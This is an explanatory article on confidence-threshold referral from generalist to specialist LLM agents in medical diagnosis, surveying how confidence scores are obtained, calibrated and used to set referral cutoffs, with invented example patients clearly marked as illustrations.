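# Confidence-threshold referral from a generalist to specialist LLM agents in medical diagnosis

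## The referral rule and the system around it

Confidence-threshold referral is a method for dividing medical cases among AI agents. A generalist agent reads every case and names a diagnosis. The case then goes to an agent that specialises in one field of medicine if the generalist's confidence falls below a fixed cutoff, or if the diagnosis is on a list of conditions that always require referral. Otherwise, the generalist's diagnosis stands.

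Referral from a generalist to specialist LLM agents follows the ordinary route from family doctor to hospital clinic. *Beyond Direct Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) bases its diagnostic system on this route, in which a general practitioner forms a preliminary diagnosis and refers the patient to a specialist if necessary, and several specialists confer on complicated illnesses. Like a family doctor, a generalist agent that refers everybody is no use as a filter, and one that refers too few patients will eventually miss somebody who is seriously ill.

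### Agents, generalist and specialist

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, including answers to questions. A model that only takes in a few symptoms and returns a diagnosis is not yet an agent. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent only if it could do at least one of four things: work in several steps, with the output of one step shaping the next; call on outside tools or databases as it went; carry memory from step to step; or divide the work among roles with delegated responsibilities. This definition depends on how engineers build the system, so the same model can be a plain chatbot in one product and part of an agent in another.

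A referral system is defined by the division of roles between its agents, which can all run on the same underlying model. The generalist agent sees every case first, gives a preliminary diagnosis and decides whether to refer. Each specialist agent covers one medical field and receives the cases that the generalist refers to it. Developers can make a specialist by instructing the model to act as, say, a cardiologist, by training it further on cardiology, or by giving it reference material. Wang and colleagues used the last method, giving each copy of an open model a knowledge profile of one disease from the US National Institutes of Health. On a data set of four childhood diseases, each copy recognised more cases of its own disease than did the other copies or the same model without a profile.

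The main reason to refer only some cases to specialists is to save computation. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenManus, an agent system that plans in steps and uses tools, with Llama-4, the language model inside it. On simulated conversations between doctor and patient, the best version of OpenManus reached the right diagnosis in 60.3% of cases and Llama-4 alone in 51.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenManus used about 169,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per case, while Llama-4 used under 15,000. OpenManus is not a team of medical specialists, but such a team also uses more tokens as it grows, because each added agent has to read the case and write about it.

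### The rule in KG4Diagnosis

*KG4Diagnosis* (Zuo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; first posted in December 2024) gives a compact version of the referral rule. Its two-tier system has a generalist agent that receives the patient and four specialist agents, for cardiology (the heart), neurology (the brain and nerves), endocrinology (hormones) and rheumatology (joints and autoimmune disease).

The agents draw on a knowledge graph, a network that records how things like diseases, symptoms and treatments are related. Software extracts the graph, which covers 362 common diseases, from medical texts with some human guidance. Grounding the agents in recorded medical knowledge is meant to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make fluent but false statements.

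Write x for the preliminary diagnosis, c for the confidence that the system attaches to it (a number from 0 to 1), τ for the cutoff and L for the referral list. The rule is then:

> Refer the case if c < τ or x ∈ L, with τ = 0.7. Otherwise answer it.

The generalist agent refers a case to a specialist if its confidence c is below 0.7 or its diagnosis x is on the list, so a listed diagnosis is referred even when confidence is high. A case that the generalist answers without referral, because c is at least 0.7 and x is off the list, is a *kept case*. If the cutoff were 0, only listed diagnoses would be referred, and if it were above 1, every patient would go to a specialist.

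The confidence cutoff covers cases where the diagnosis may be wrong, and the list covers patients who should see a specialist even when it is right. Both conditions depend on the diagnosis x, so once the generalist has settled on one, the patient's symptoms affect the decision only insofar as they have already changed its confidence.

### What the paper leaves open

Zuo and colleagues do not explain how the system computes the confidence score c, so a developer could not rebuild the rule from the paper alone. The developer could ask the model to state its confidence as a number, use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or ask the same question several times and count how often the model gives the same diagnosis. These methods can give different values for the same patient.

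They also give no reason for choosing 0.7. If c were a true probability, the generalist's diagnosis would be wrong in three out of ten cases kept at exactly 0.7. Whether that is tolerable depends on the illness. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) used data to set their threshold. Their simulated doctor questions a patient until one diagnosis reaches 95% confidence or twenty turns have passed, and they picked the 95% on a set of 300 cases reserved for the purpose. That threshold decides when to stop asking questions, not when to refer, so the figure doesn't carry over, but the same procedure would work for a referral threshold.

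The contents of the list are also missing. Zuo and colleagues describe it as holding diagnoses that need specialised expertise, which only partly overlap with dangerous diagnoses. Rheumatoid arthritis needs a specialist, but it usually does its damage over months and years. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, can kill within minutes, but any doctor can give the first treatment, an injection of adrenaline. The list could therefore leave out anaphylaxis and still match its description.

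The paper says the design produces far fewer wrong diagnoses than a language model working alone, but it reports no test of the referral rule and leaves experiments on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, to future work. It is unknown how many patients the rule refers, how many of those needed referral, and how many others needed it but were not referred.

No such test seems to have appeared since. *MedMASLab* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of multi-agent methods on eleven medical benchmarks under common conditions, but did not include KG4Diagnosis. *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) comes closer. It cites KG4Diagnosis as earlier work, but tests its own hierarchy of agents on 302 rare-disease cases. A "resident" agent lists three diagnoses, a "senior resident" cuts them to two and an "attending physician" picks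 one. The hierarchy scored 50.0%, against 48.5% for a single agent, on a scale that gives half marks for near misses. Every case went through all three agents, with no confidence score or cutoff, so even a larger gap would not have shown which patients a generalist can safely keep.

### Three invented patients

The cases below illustrate how the rule behaves. In the absence of data, their diagnoses and confidence figures are invented.

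The first patient has an itchy rash on both forearms. The generalist agent diagnoses contact dermatitis, a skin reaction to something the patient has touched, with confidence 0.55. That is below the 0.7 threshold, so the case goes to a specialist whatever the list contains. It is less clear which specialist should receive it, because none of the four in KG4Diagnosis is a dermatologist. The nearest is probably rheumatology, since several autoimmune diseases show on the skin. The rule can therefore refer a case even when the system has no suitable specialist for it.

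The second patient wakes every morning with stiff, swollen finger joints in both hands. The generalist diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis with a confidence of 0.82, which is above the cutoff. If rheumatoid arthritis is on the list, as seems likely in a system with a rheumatology agent, the case still goes to rheumatology, as it would at 0.99. This is sensible even if the generalist is right, because the patient may need years of drugs that suppress the immune system, and a specialist should choose and monitor them.

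The third patient has the worst headache of her life, which reached full force within seconds. The agent names migraine with a confidence of 0.88. Family doctors treat migraine all the time, so suppose it is not on the list. Neither condition for referral is met, and the generalist keeps the case. But a sudden, severe headache is also the classic sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that calls for an immediate hospital scan. If she has one, she goes home with advice about migraine even though the rule worked as written. Adding subarachnoid haemorrhage to the list would not have helped her, because the rule checks the list only for the diagnosis that the agent named, which was migraine.

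Whether a referral decision was right depends on what the patient turns out to need, which gives four outcomes:

| | Agent refers the case | Agent keeps the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient needed a specialist** | Correct referral | Missed escalation |
| **Patient needed no specialist, and the generalist agent was right** | Unnecessary referral | Correctly kept case |

A *missed escalation* is a kept case that needed a specialist, such as the woman with the bleed. An *unnecessary referral* is a referred case that the generalist agent had right and that needed no specialist. The first patient was an unnecessary referral if the rash was contact dermatitis after all and cleared up with a mild cream. If a generalist agent mistakes one passing virus for another in a patient who needs no specialist, that is a diagnostic error but not a missed escalation.

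Of the two mistakes in the table, an unnecessary referral is easier to notice, because a specialist agent looks at the case and can report that there was little to do. The system does nothing further after a missed escalation, so the error is found only if the patient returns or someone audits the cases the generalist kept.

### Routing by complexity, and consulting specialists every time

A system can refer a case before diagnosing it. In *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), a moderator agent acting as a general practitioner first judges how complex a case is. A low-complexity case goes to a single primary-care agent. A moderate one goes to a team of specialist agents that discuss it over several rounds until they agree, with feedback from the moderator when they don't. A high-complexity case passes through a series of teams, each of which writes a report for the next. Questions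 took an average of 14.7 seconds at low complexity, 95.5 at moderate and 226 at high.

Unlike KG4Diagnosis, this system has reported test results. Kim and colleagues tested it on 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, mostly using GPT-4, and it had the best accuracy on seven. On text-only questions, the adaptive system scored 81.2%, compared with 64.2% when every question went to the single agent and 65.8% when every question went through the full series of teams. So in this experiment, referring every question to the largest group added little, and the gain came from matching the question to the group.

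The system therefore depends heavily on the moderator's judgement, which Kim and colleagues checked on 25 exam questions. They had the system answer each question ten times at each level of complexity to find the level that produced the most correct answers. The moderator chose that level with an estimated probability of 0.81 ± 0.29. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, the spread is wide, and the test measures the moderator's choices against the system's own success rate, not a doctor's opinion about who needed a specialist. The advantage also shrank when Qian and colleagues retested MDAgents with Qwen-2.5VL-7B, a much smaller model. MDAgents averaged 56.8% across their benchmarks, compared with 54.1% for the model alone, and scored half a point lower than the model alone on MedQA.

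In MDAgents, the moderator judges the case itself, so a mistaken diagnosis of migraine could not have kept the woman with the headache from a specialist. But the low category covers simple, well-defined problems and common acute illnesses, and a lone headache in an otherwise healthy person could easily be mistaken for one of those. Some newer systems sort cases in a similar way. *MedCoRAG* (2026), a system for liver disease, sends some cases to a generalist agent alone, but would send a patient with jaundice, signs of kidney trouble and a rash after starting a new drug to liver, kidney and skin agents together.

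Other systems consult specialists in every case rather than deciding whether to refer. In Wang and colleagues' system, every specialist agent assigns probabilities to the possible diseases, and a small trained network merges the results. In Sanghvi and colleagues' panel, nine specialist agents and one general physician agent review the same conversation before another agent selects the final candidates. In *MedCollab* (2026), a general-practitioner agent scores 23 hospital departments for their relevance to the patient and recruits the top five.

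A missed escalation, as defined in the table, cannot occur when specialists see every case. The patient can still get the wrong specialists, or the right one can fail to persuade the others, and the system needs several opinions even for simple cases. Vayani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of consultations in *MedRoute*. Their general-practitioner agent picks one specialist, reads its opinion, and decides whether to consult another. They train the agent by trial and error with a reward of γ^l for a correct final diagnosis and nothing for a wrong one, where l is the number of steps and γ is at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a correct answer would earn 0.9 after one consultation and about 0.59 after five. The agent therefore learns to consult fewer specialists, though it always consults at least one.

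## The confidence number and how well it tracks correctness

A misleading confidence c makes the referral decision unreliable, even with a carefully chosen cutoff τ. How far c can be trusted depends partly on whether it comes from a stated number, token probabilities or agreement between repeated runs.

### Asking the model to state it

To get a stated confidence, the system prompts the model to write its diagnosis and a number in a fixed format. It then uses pattern matching to extract the number, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and compares it with τ. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) used a single message that asked for the letter of an exam answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and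 colleagues, 2026) used two messages. The first obtained an answer, and the second showed the model that answer and asked only for a score.

A prompt can also define what the confidence numbers mean. In MeDxAgent, Sanghvi and colleagues reserve 95 to 100 for definitive evidence, 70 to 80 for a likely diagnosis with some remaining uncertainty, and 50 to 69 for a possible diagnosis that needs more information. On that scale, a cutoff of 0.7 keeps the likely diagnoses and refers the merely possible ones. The prompt also tells the model to make its scores "calibrated", but the instruction alone doesn't ensure that they are. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested several wordings of the request on questions about medical images, and none consistently brought confidence closer to accuracy.

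Sometimes the model leaves the number out, and the parser needs a rule for that. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent must end its output with the word CONFIDENCE and a decimal. If that line is missing, the parser sets confidence to 0.0. The system hands over to a clinician below 0.75, so a missing number always leads to human review. Developers have to set this default deliberately, because in most programming languages checking whether "not a number" (NaN) is less than a threshold returns false. If the parser returned NaN for a missing number, the test c < τ could fail, leaving the case with the generalist.

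Treating every unreadable or unfinished response as a deferral is a safe default, but it can refer cases for reasons unrelated to the patient. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) used this default in *Answer or Defer?*, which tested eight models on brain scans. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, one reasoning model finished its answer on only 66.8% of the images because the limit cut off its reasoning. Raising the limit brought that above 99%.

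The larger problem is that stated confidence numbers cluster near the top of the scale. Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models available in 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, usually a multiple of five, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100 and got about 60% of the questions right. With any of these models, a cutoff of 0.7 would have referred almost none of the questions.

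The number also depends on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that two formats put the questions in the same order. The choice format gave 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, so answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore answer, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. These were general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and the largest model had only 7 billion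 parameters, so the figures may not apply to a large medical system. Even so, a developer who rewords the confidence prompt should assume that the old cutoff no longer applies.

### Reading the probabilities of its tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some models let software record these probabilities. In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so one probability is enough. A diagnosis in free text usually takes several tokens, and the system has to combine their probabilities. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, use the geometric mean:

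> S = exp[ (1/k) × Σ log P(tᵢ) ]

Here k is the number of tokens in the diagnosis, and P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given everything before it.

Averaging the probabilities of a long medical term's pieces can overstate the model's confidence in the term. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote in five pieces, starting with "Ant". The model gave "Ant" a very low probability, but once it had written that, the remaining pieces were highly predictable. The average probability was 0.754, which would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Predictable spelling also inflates a geometric mean. If the first piece had a probability of 0.2 and the other four had 0.99 each, the probability of the whole phrase would be about 0.19, but the geometric mean would be 0.72.

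Even so, token probabilities tracked correctness much better than stated confidence did on exam questions. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Across the nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.70 for stated confidence and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the probability of the answer letter. The best cutoffs for token probability were between 91% and 100%, far above 0.7. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not supply them at the time.

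### Running the case several times

Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, so a second run of the same case can produce a different diagnosis. To measure agreement, the system runs the case N times and, in the simplest version, takes the share of runs that gave the most common diagnosis. If four of five runs produce a diagnosis of migraine, the confidence c is 0.8.

Free text complicates the count, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis. One solution is to group answers with the same meaning before counting. Zhang and colleagues instead use a sentence encoder, a program that turns each diagnosis into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. They compute the similarity of every pair of runs (1 for identical phrases) and take the average:

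> S = 2 / [N(N − 1)] × Σ sim(i, j), summed over all pairs of runs

Agreement is useful only if the runs are independent. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three agents answer medical exam questions separately, read a joint report on their analyses and then vote again. The agents became unanimous more often, but the AUC of their agreement fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57. On US exam questions, unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when they had first split two to one. A final vote count gives both groups the same score. A system that lets agents confer before it decides whether to refer should therefore take c from the votes they cast before conferring.

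Independent runs of one model can still repeat the same mistake. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has seen far more flu than anything else may answer "flu" in every run, and the perfect agreement then reflects its training data more than the patient. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens by running exam questions eight times each. On 746 questions all eight first answers agreed, and on 100 of those the shared answer was wrong. All 746 have an agreement of 1, so no agreement cutoff can separate the 100 wrong answers from the right ones. Showing the model evidence against its answer helped somewhat, as it then changed 14.0–26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of right ones.

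None of the three methods is always best. Ren and colleagues compared 27 versions of them on three sets of medical cases, using Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1. Stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong diagnoses on simulated patient records and doctor–patient conversations. It did poorly on exam cases, where agreement worked best. With the same model, one token-based score had an AUC of 0.766 on the exam cases and 0.501 on the simulated records.

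Their own method, MedConf, looks up the expected symptoms of the preliminary diagnosis and has the model label each one as supported by the patient's account, missing from it or contradicted by it. The model then bases its confidence score on these labels. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the score for appendicitis was only 30 because the more decisive symptoms were still missing. On the simulated records with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods.

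### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers. For example, a calibrated model is right in about 70% of the cases where it gives a score of 0.7. The score discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The three invented models below each diagnose 100 patients and get 90 right.

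| Model | Confidence given | Diagnoses right | AUC | Kept at a cutoff of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 0.90 for all 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.50 | 100 cases, 10 wrong |
| **Overconfident** | 0.99 for 90 patients, 0.95 for 10 | 90 of 90, 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 100 cases, 10 wrong |
| **Calibrated and informative** | 0.95 for 80 patients, 0.70 for 20 | 76 of 80, 14 of 20 | 0.72 | 80 cases, 4 wrong |

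The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff separates its right diagnoses from its wrong ones. Any cutoff up to 0.90 keeps all 100 patients, including the ten with a wrong diagnosis, and any higher cutoff refers everybody. The overconfident model is badly calibrated because it gives 0.95 to ten patients and is wrong about all of them, but a cutoff of 0.97 would refer exactly those ten. A developer who looked only at calibration would choose the flat model, which is worse for deciding whom to refer.

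The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

> ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. The flat model has an ECE of 0. If both of the overconfident model's scores fall in the same bin, its average confidence there is 0.986 and its accuracy is 0.90, so its ECE is 0.086.

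Boie and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of six commercial models on 2,000 medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.060, and GPT-4o the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration. ECE differed more between medical fields than between models, averaging 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to different accuracy in different fields, even within one model, and a generalist agent with a single cutoff for all of medicine cannot account for this.

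A low ECE can also hide poor discrimination in practice. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of improving stated confidence on questions about medical images. SteerConf, which prompts a model several times and combines the results, reached an ECE of 0.050 with an AUC of 0.693. The paper's own training method had a much worse ECE of 0.184 but an AUC of 0.926. SteerConf's scores clustered around the model's average accuracy, much like those of the flat model in the table. Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern on 842 questions. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of a score based on agreement across ten runs, but also about half the power to separate questions the models got right from those they got wrong. Discrimination matters more for referral if a developer can set the cutoff from data, while calibration matters when somebody picks a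 cutoff like 0.7 in advance and expects it to mean a 70% chance of being correct.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every possible confidence cutoff on images from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. The models had to say whether each image showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Hundreds of answers often shared a single confidence, such as 0.90, so a cutoff had to keep or reject them all together. For all eight models, no cutoff brought the error rate among kept answers down to 5% or less. When 10% errors were allowed, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers for 24.4% of the images, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. These were fairly small open models, and the task was hard because they saw only single slices of a scan, without the patient's history.

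The failure occurred because Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether the answer was correct. Its average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it reported one that wasn't there. When it reported no abnormality, the average was 0.905, whether it was right or wrong. With a confidence cutoff, a generalist agent that behaved this way would refer certain diagnoses because it always gave them low confidence, and keep others even when they were wrong.

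### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each raw score with a better estimate of the chance of being right. The developer collects cases with known diagnoses, compares the scores with the results and fits a curve. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

> c′ = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a × c + b)])

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow more complicated patterns than Platt scaling but needs more data, because with few cases the steps may fit noise in the sample. Pylarinou and colleagues say that their agents' raw scores are not probabilities and propose both methods for a group of 94 patients, which is a small sample for isotonic regression.

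Platt scaling and isotonic regression both greatly reduce calibration error. On open-ended questions about medical images, Byun and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.419 in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Platt scaling cut it to 0.042 and isotonic regression to 0.035. When ECE was calculated with equal numbers of cases in each bin, it was still about 0.10 after recalibration.

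But recalibration hardly changes discrimination. One of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an AUC of 0.710 on the open-ended questions before recalibration and 0.710 after either method. A curve g that always rises keeps the scores in the same order, so c < τ exactly when g(c) < g(τ). The developer could therefore make the same referral decisions with the old scores by using a different cutoff. Isotonic regression can lose information, because each level stretch of the staircase gives the same score to cases whose scores used to differ. The flat model gives all 100 patients a confidence of 0.90, so any curve moves them all to the same new number.

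Recalibration does change the effect of an existing cutoff. Across all the image questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's average confidence, measured by agreement between runs, was 0.943, but only 60.5% of its answers were right. With a cutoff of 0.7, a system using those raw scores would keep most cases. After recalibration, most scores would probably fall near 0.6, and the same cutoff would refer most cases, which is safer but involves hardly any filtering.

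The cases used to fit the curve have to resemble the patients the system will see. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also tested their models on scans of healthy volunteers, where the right answer was always "no abnormality". Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 83.7% of these right but found only 4.2% of the lesions in the glioma patients. If the curve had been fitted mostly on healthy people, the model would have looked accurate because it almost never reported a tumour.

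Better discrimination requires new information about the case. Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether the model's answer depended on the image, and used it to lower the confidence of answers that apparently did not. This raised the AUC by an average of 0.053 across eight models. A separate curve for each medical field can also help, because it can rank a doubtful cardiology case below a safer dermatology case with the same raw score.

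### The Dresden study

The most detailed test of a confidence cutoff in a medical agent comes from Zhang and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology (*Nature Medicine*, September 2026). A physician agent questioned a simulated patient, requested results such as blood tests and radiology reports, and submitted one diagnosis after at most ten turns. The 551 cases came from the records of a Boston hospital and covered seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and urinary tract infection. The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

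The researchers ran every case five times and compared how well several confidence scores tracked correctness. Agreement between the five diagnoses had an AUC of 0.860, against 0.747 for token probability, a statistically significant difference. Agreement also performed best with three other models. The study counted hedging words such as "may" and "possible" in the agent's reasoning instead of asking it to state a number, and the absence of such words had an AUC of 0.792. The density of medical terms in the reasoning scored 0.426, slightly worse than chance, so technical language did not indicate that the agent was right.

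With a cutoff of 0.90 on agreement, the system kept 272 of the 551 cases, or 49.4%, and 98.9% of the kept diagnoses were right. Only three were wrong. The full results were:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | 269 | 3 |
| **Deferred** | 230 | 49 |

The cutoff therefore caught 49 of the agent's 52 errors, but it also deferred 230 cases that the agent had right. Token probability did worse. Even at a cutoff of 0.98, it kept only 22.5% of cases, and the agent was right on 97.6% of those. The first cutoff left three errors among the 272 cases it kept, and a statistical bound on that error rate would show how far it can be guaranteed for future patients.

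With a threshold of 0.90, one clearly different diagnosis in five runs is enough to defer a case. Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs give an identical diagnosis and the fifth gives another, six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have some lower similarity s, so the score is (6 + 4s)/10. The score reaches 0.90 only if s is at least 0.75.

This study deferred cases to clinicians, not to specialist agents. Its results support using agreement to decide which cases to keep, but they do not show whether specialist agents would have corrected the 49 errors. The study also counted only wrong diagnoses as errors, not missed escalations. A correctly diagnosed appendicitis still needs a surgeon, so keeping that case would be a missed escalation, but it would not be counted among the three errors.

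Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the patient's account is unreliable. They removed the main complaint and the medical history from the simulated patient's instructions, so the patient had to make up its answers. The physician agent could still request test results, but its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, as a useful confidence score should, and its AUC was still high at 0.875. Token probability fell much less, so a cutoff based on it would have missed much of the drop in accuracy. For pneumonia, token probability rose above 0.90 while accuracy fell.

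The results were weaker on a broader set of patients. VivaBench contains 990 published case reports, many of them difficult, from ten groups of specialties. Using another open model, Qwen-3.5, the agent got 72.2% of these right, and the AUC of agreement was 0.719. Accuracy on kept cases peaked at a cutoff of 0.85, where the agent kept 32.0% of cases and got 89.9% of them right. About one kept diagnosis in ten was therefore wrong, compared with about one in ninety on the Boston cases. VivaBench is closer to the range of patients a generalist agent would see, though published case reports are probably harder than ordinary clinic cases.

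Physicians reviewed ten of the VivaBench cases that the system had kept with high agreement but scored as wrong. Some of these errors were arguable. In one, the agent diagnosed acute pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, and only later tests revealed the patient's tuberculosis. In others, the agent settled on a familiar but wrong explanation and repeated it. For example, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Such errors can misdirect a patient's care, and a higher cutoff on agreement won't reliably catch them.

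More runs per case reduced the number of errors on the Boston cases but used more computation. With the cutoff fixed at 0.90, three runs per case left seven errors among the kept cases, five runs left three, and ten runs left one. The share kept fell from 51.7% to 49.4% and then to 46.3%. Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one, because each run repeats the whole conversation with the patient. This offsets some of the computation that selective referral is meant to save. If a team of specialists uses less than five times as much computation as one generalist run, sending every patient to the team could take less computation than measuring agreement across five runs.

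A cutoff that works in one set-up may not work in another. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the sentence encoder, a cutoff of 0.85 kept 73.9% of cases with one encoder and 62.6% with another, and the larger share was no more accurate. The randomness in the model's word choice also affected the results, and different models needed different cutoffs to reach the same balance between accuracy and the share kept. A hospital that copied the figure of 0.90 from this study without copying the model, the encoder and the settings could keep a very different group of patients. It would have to test the cutoff on its own cases before weighing the harm of a missed patient against that of an unnecessary referral.

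## Where to set the cutoff

Choosing a cutoff means deciding how many extra referrals are worth making to prevent one wrong diagnosis. A developer who picks 0.7 has chosen that number, even without thinking about it, and a short calculation shows what it is.

### Deriving the cutoff from costs

Let p be the true chance that the generalist agent's diagnosis is right, and e the chance that the specialist agent would get the same case wrong. Let W be the loss from a wrong final diagnosis and r the loss from a referral. Both losses can be measured in money, days of illness or anything else, as long as they use the same unit.

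If the generalist keeps the case, its diagnosis is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it refers the case, the system pays r for certain and the specialist may still be wrong, so the expected cost is r + eW. Referral is cheaper when r + eW is less than (1 − p)W. Dividing by W and rearranging gives the rule:

> Refer the case if p < 1 − r/W − e.

The right-hand side is the cutoff τ. Suppose the specialist gets one case in ten wrong, so e = 0.1. A cutoff of 0.7 then means that r/W is 0.2, so one referral counts as a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis. Among 100 patients with p at exactly 0.7, the generalist would misdiagnose about 30 and the specialist about 10. Referring them all would prevent about 20 wrong diagnoses, or one for every five referrals.

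Treating a wrong diagnosis as five times as bad as a referral may be reasonable for a mild skin complaint, but that ratio is far too low for a disease that can kill. If a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as bad, r/W falls to 0.02 and the cutoff rises to 0.88. The table gives the cutoff for other combinations.

| Cost of a wrong diagnosis | Specialist wrong in 2% of cases | Wrong in 10% | Wrong in 30% |
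|---|---|---|---|
| **2 referrals** | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **5 referrals** | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **50 referrals** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| **500 referrals** | 0.978 | 0.898 | 0.698 |

The cutoff never exceeds 1 − e, however high W is, because above that confidence the generalist is more likely to be right than the specialist. For dangerous diseases, the specialist's accuracy therefore matters more than the exact weight given to an error. With e at 0.1, increasing that weight from 50 referrals to 500 raises the cutoff by less than 0.02, while cutting e to 0.02 raises it by 0.08. This assumes that the specialist's answer replaces the generalist's. A system that could weigh both answers might benefit from a referral even when the generalist's confidence is above 1 − e.

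The formula also counts only diagnostic errors, so it can't replace the referral list. With p = 1, the patient with rheumatoid arthritis would always stay with the generalist, despite needing a specialist.

### Chow's reject rule

The idea of a confidence threshold long predates language models. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), where he worked out when a machine should reject a smudged character instead of guessing. A few months later, Hellman and Raviv restated his answer in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). The machine should reject whenever the most probable class has a probability below a threshold t, which depends on the relative penalties for an error and a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020)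 gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, so a classifier should answer only when the most probable class has a probability above 80%.

Chow's rule is the referral formula with e = 0. It assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and ignores any errors that follow. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that this amounts to assuming a perfect specialist. Under that assumption, a cutoff of 0.7 treats a referral as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong diagnosis. If the specialist is wrong in a tenth of cases, the same cutoff treats a referral as 0.2 times as bad.

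A hospital may not be able to measure a missed diagnosis and an hour of computing on the same scale. It can instead set the highest error rate it will tolerate among the cases the generalist keeps and then keep as many as possible, or set the share of cases kept and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, for either target, the best rule is still to keep a case when its expected loss is below some threshold. Either target implies a relative weight for errors and referrals, but the hospital doesn't have to state it.

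Their proof shows that when many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the best rule may require the generalist to keep a random fraction of them and refer the rest. LLMs' stated confidence produces many such ties, and few hospitals would accept choosing at random between patients with the same score.

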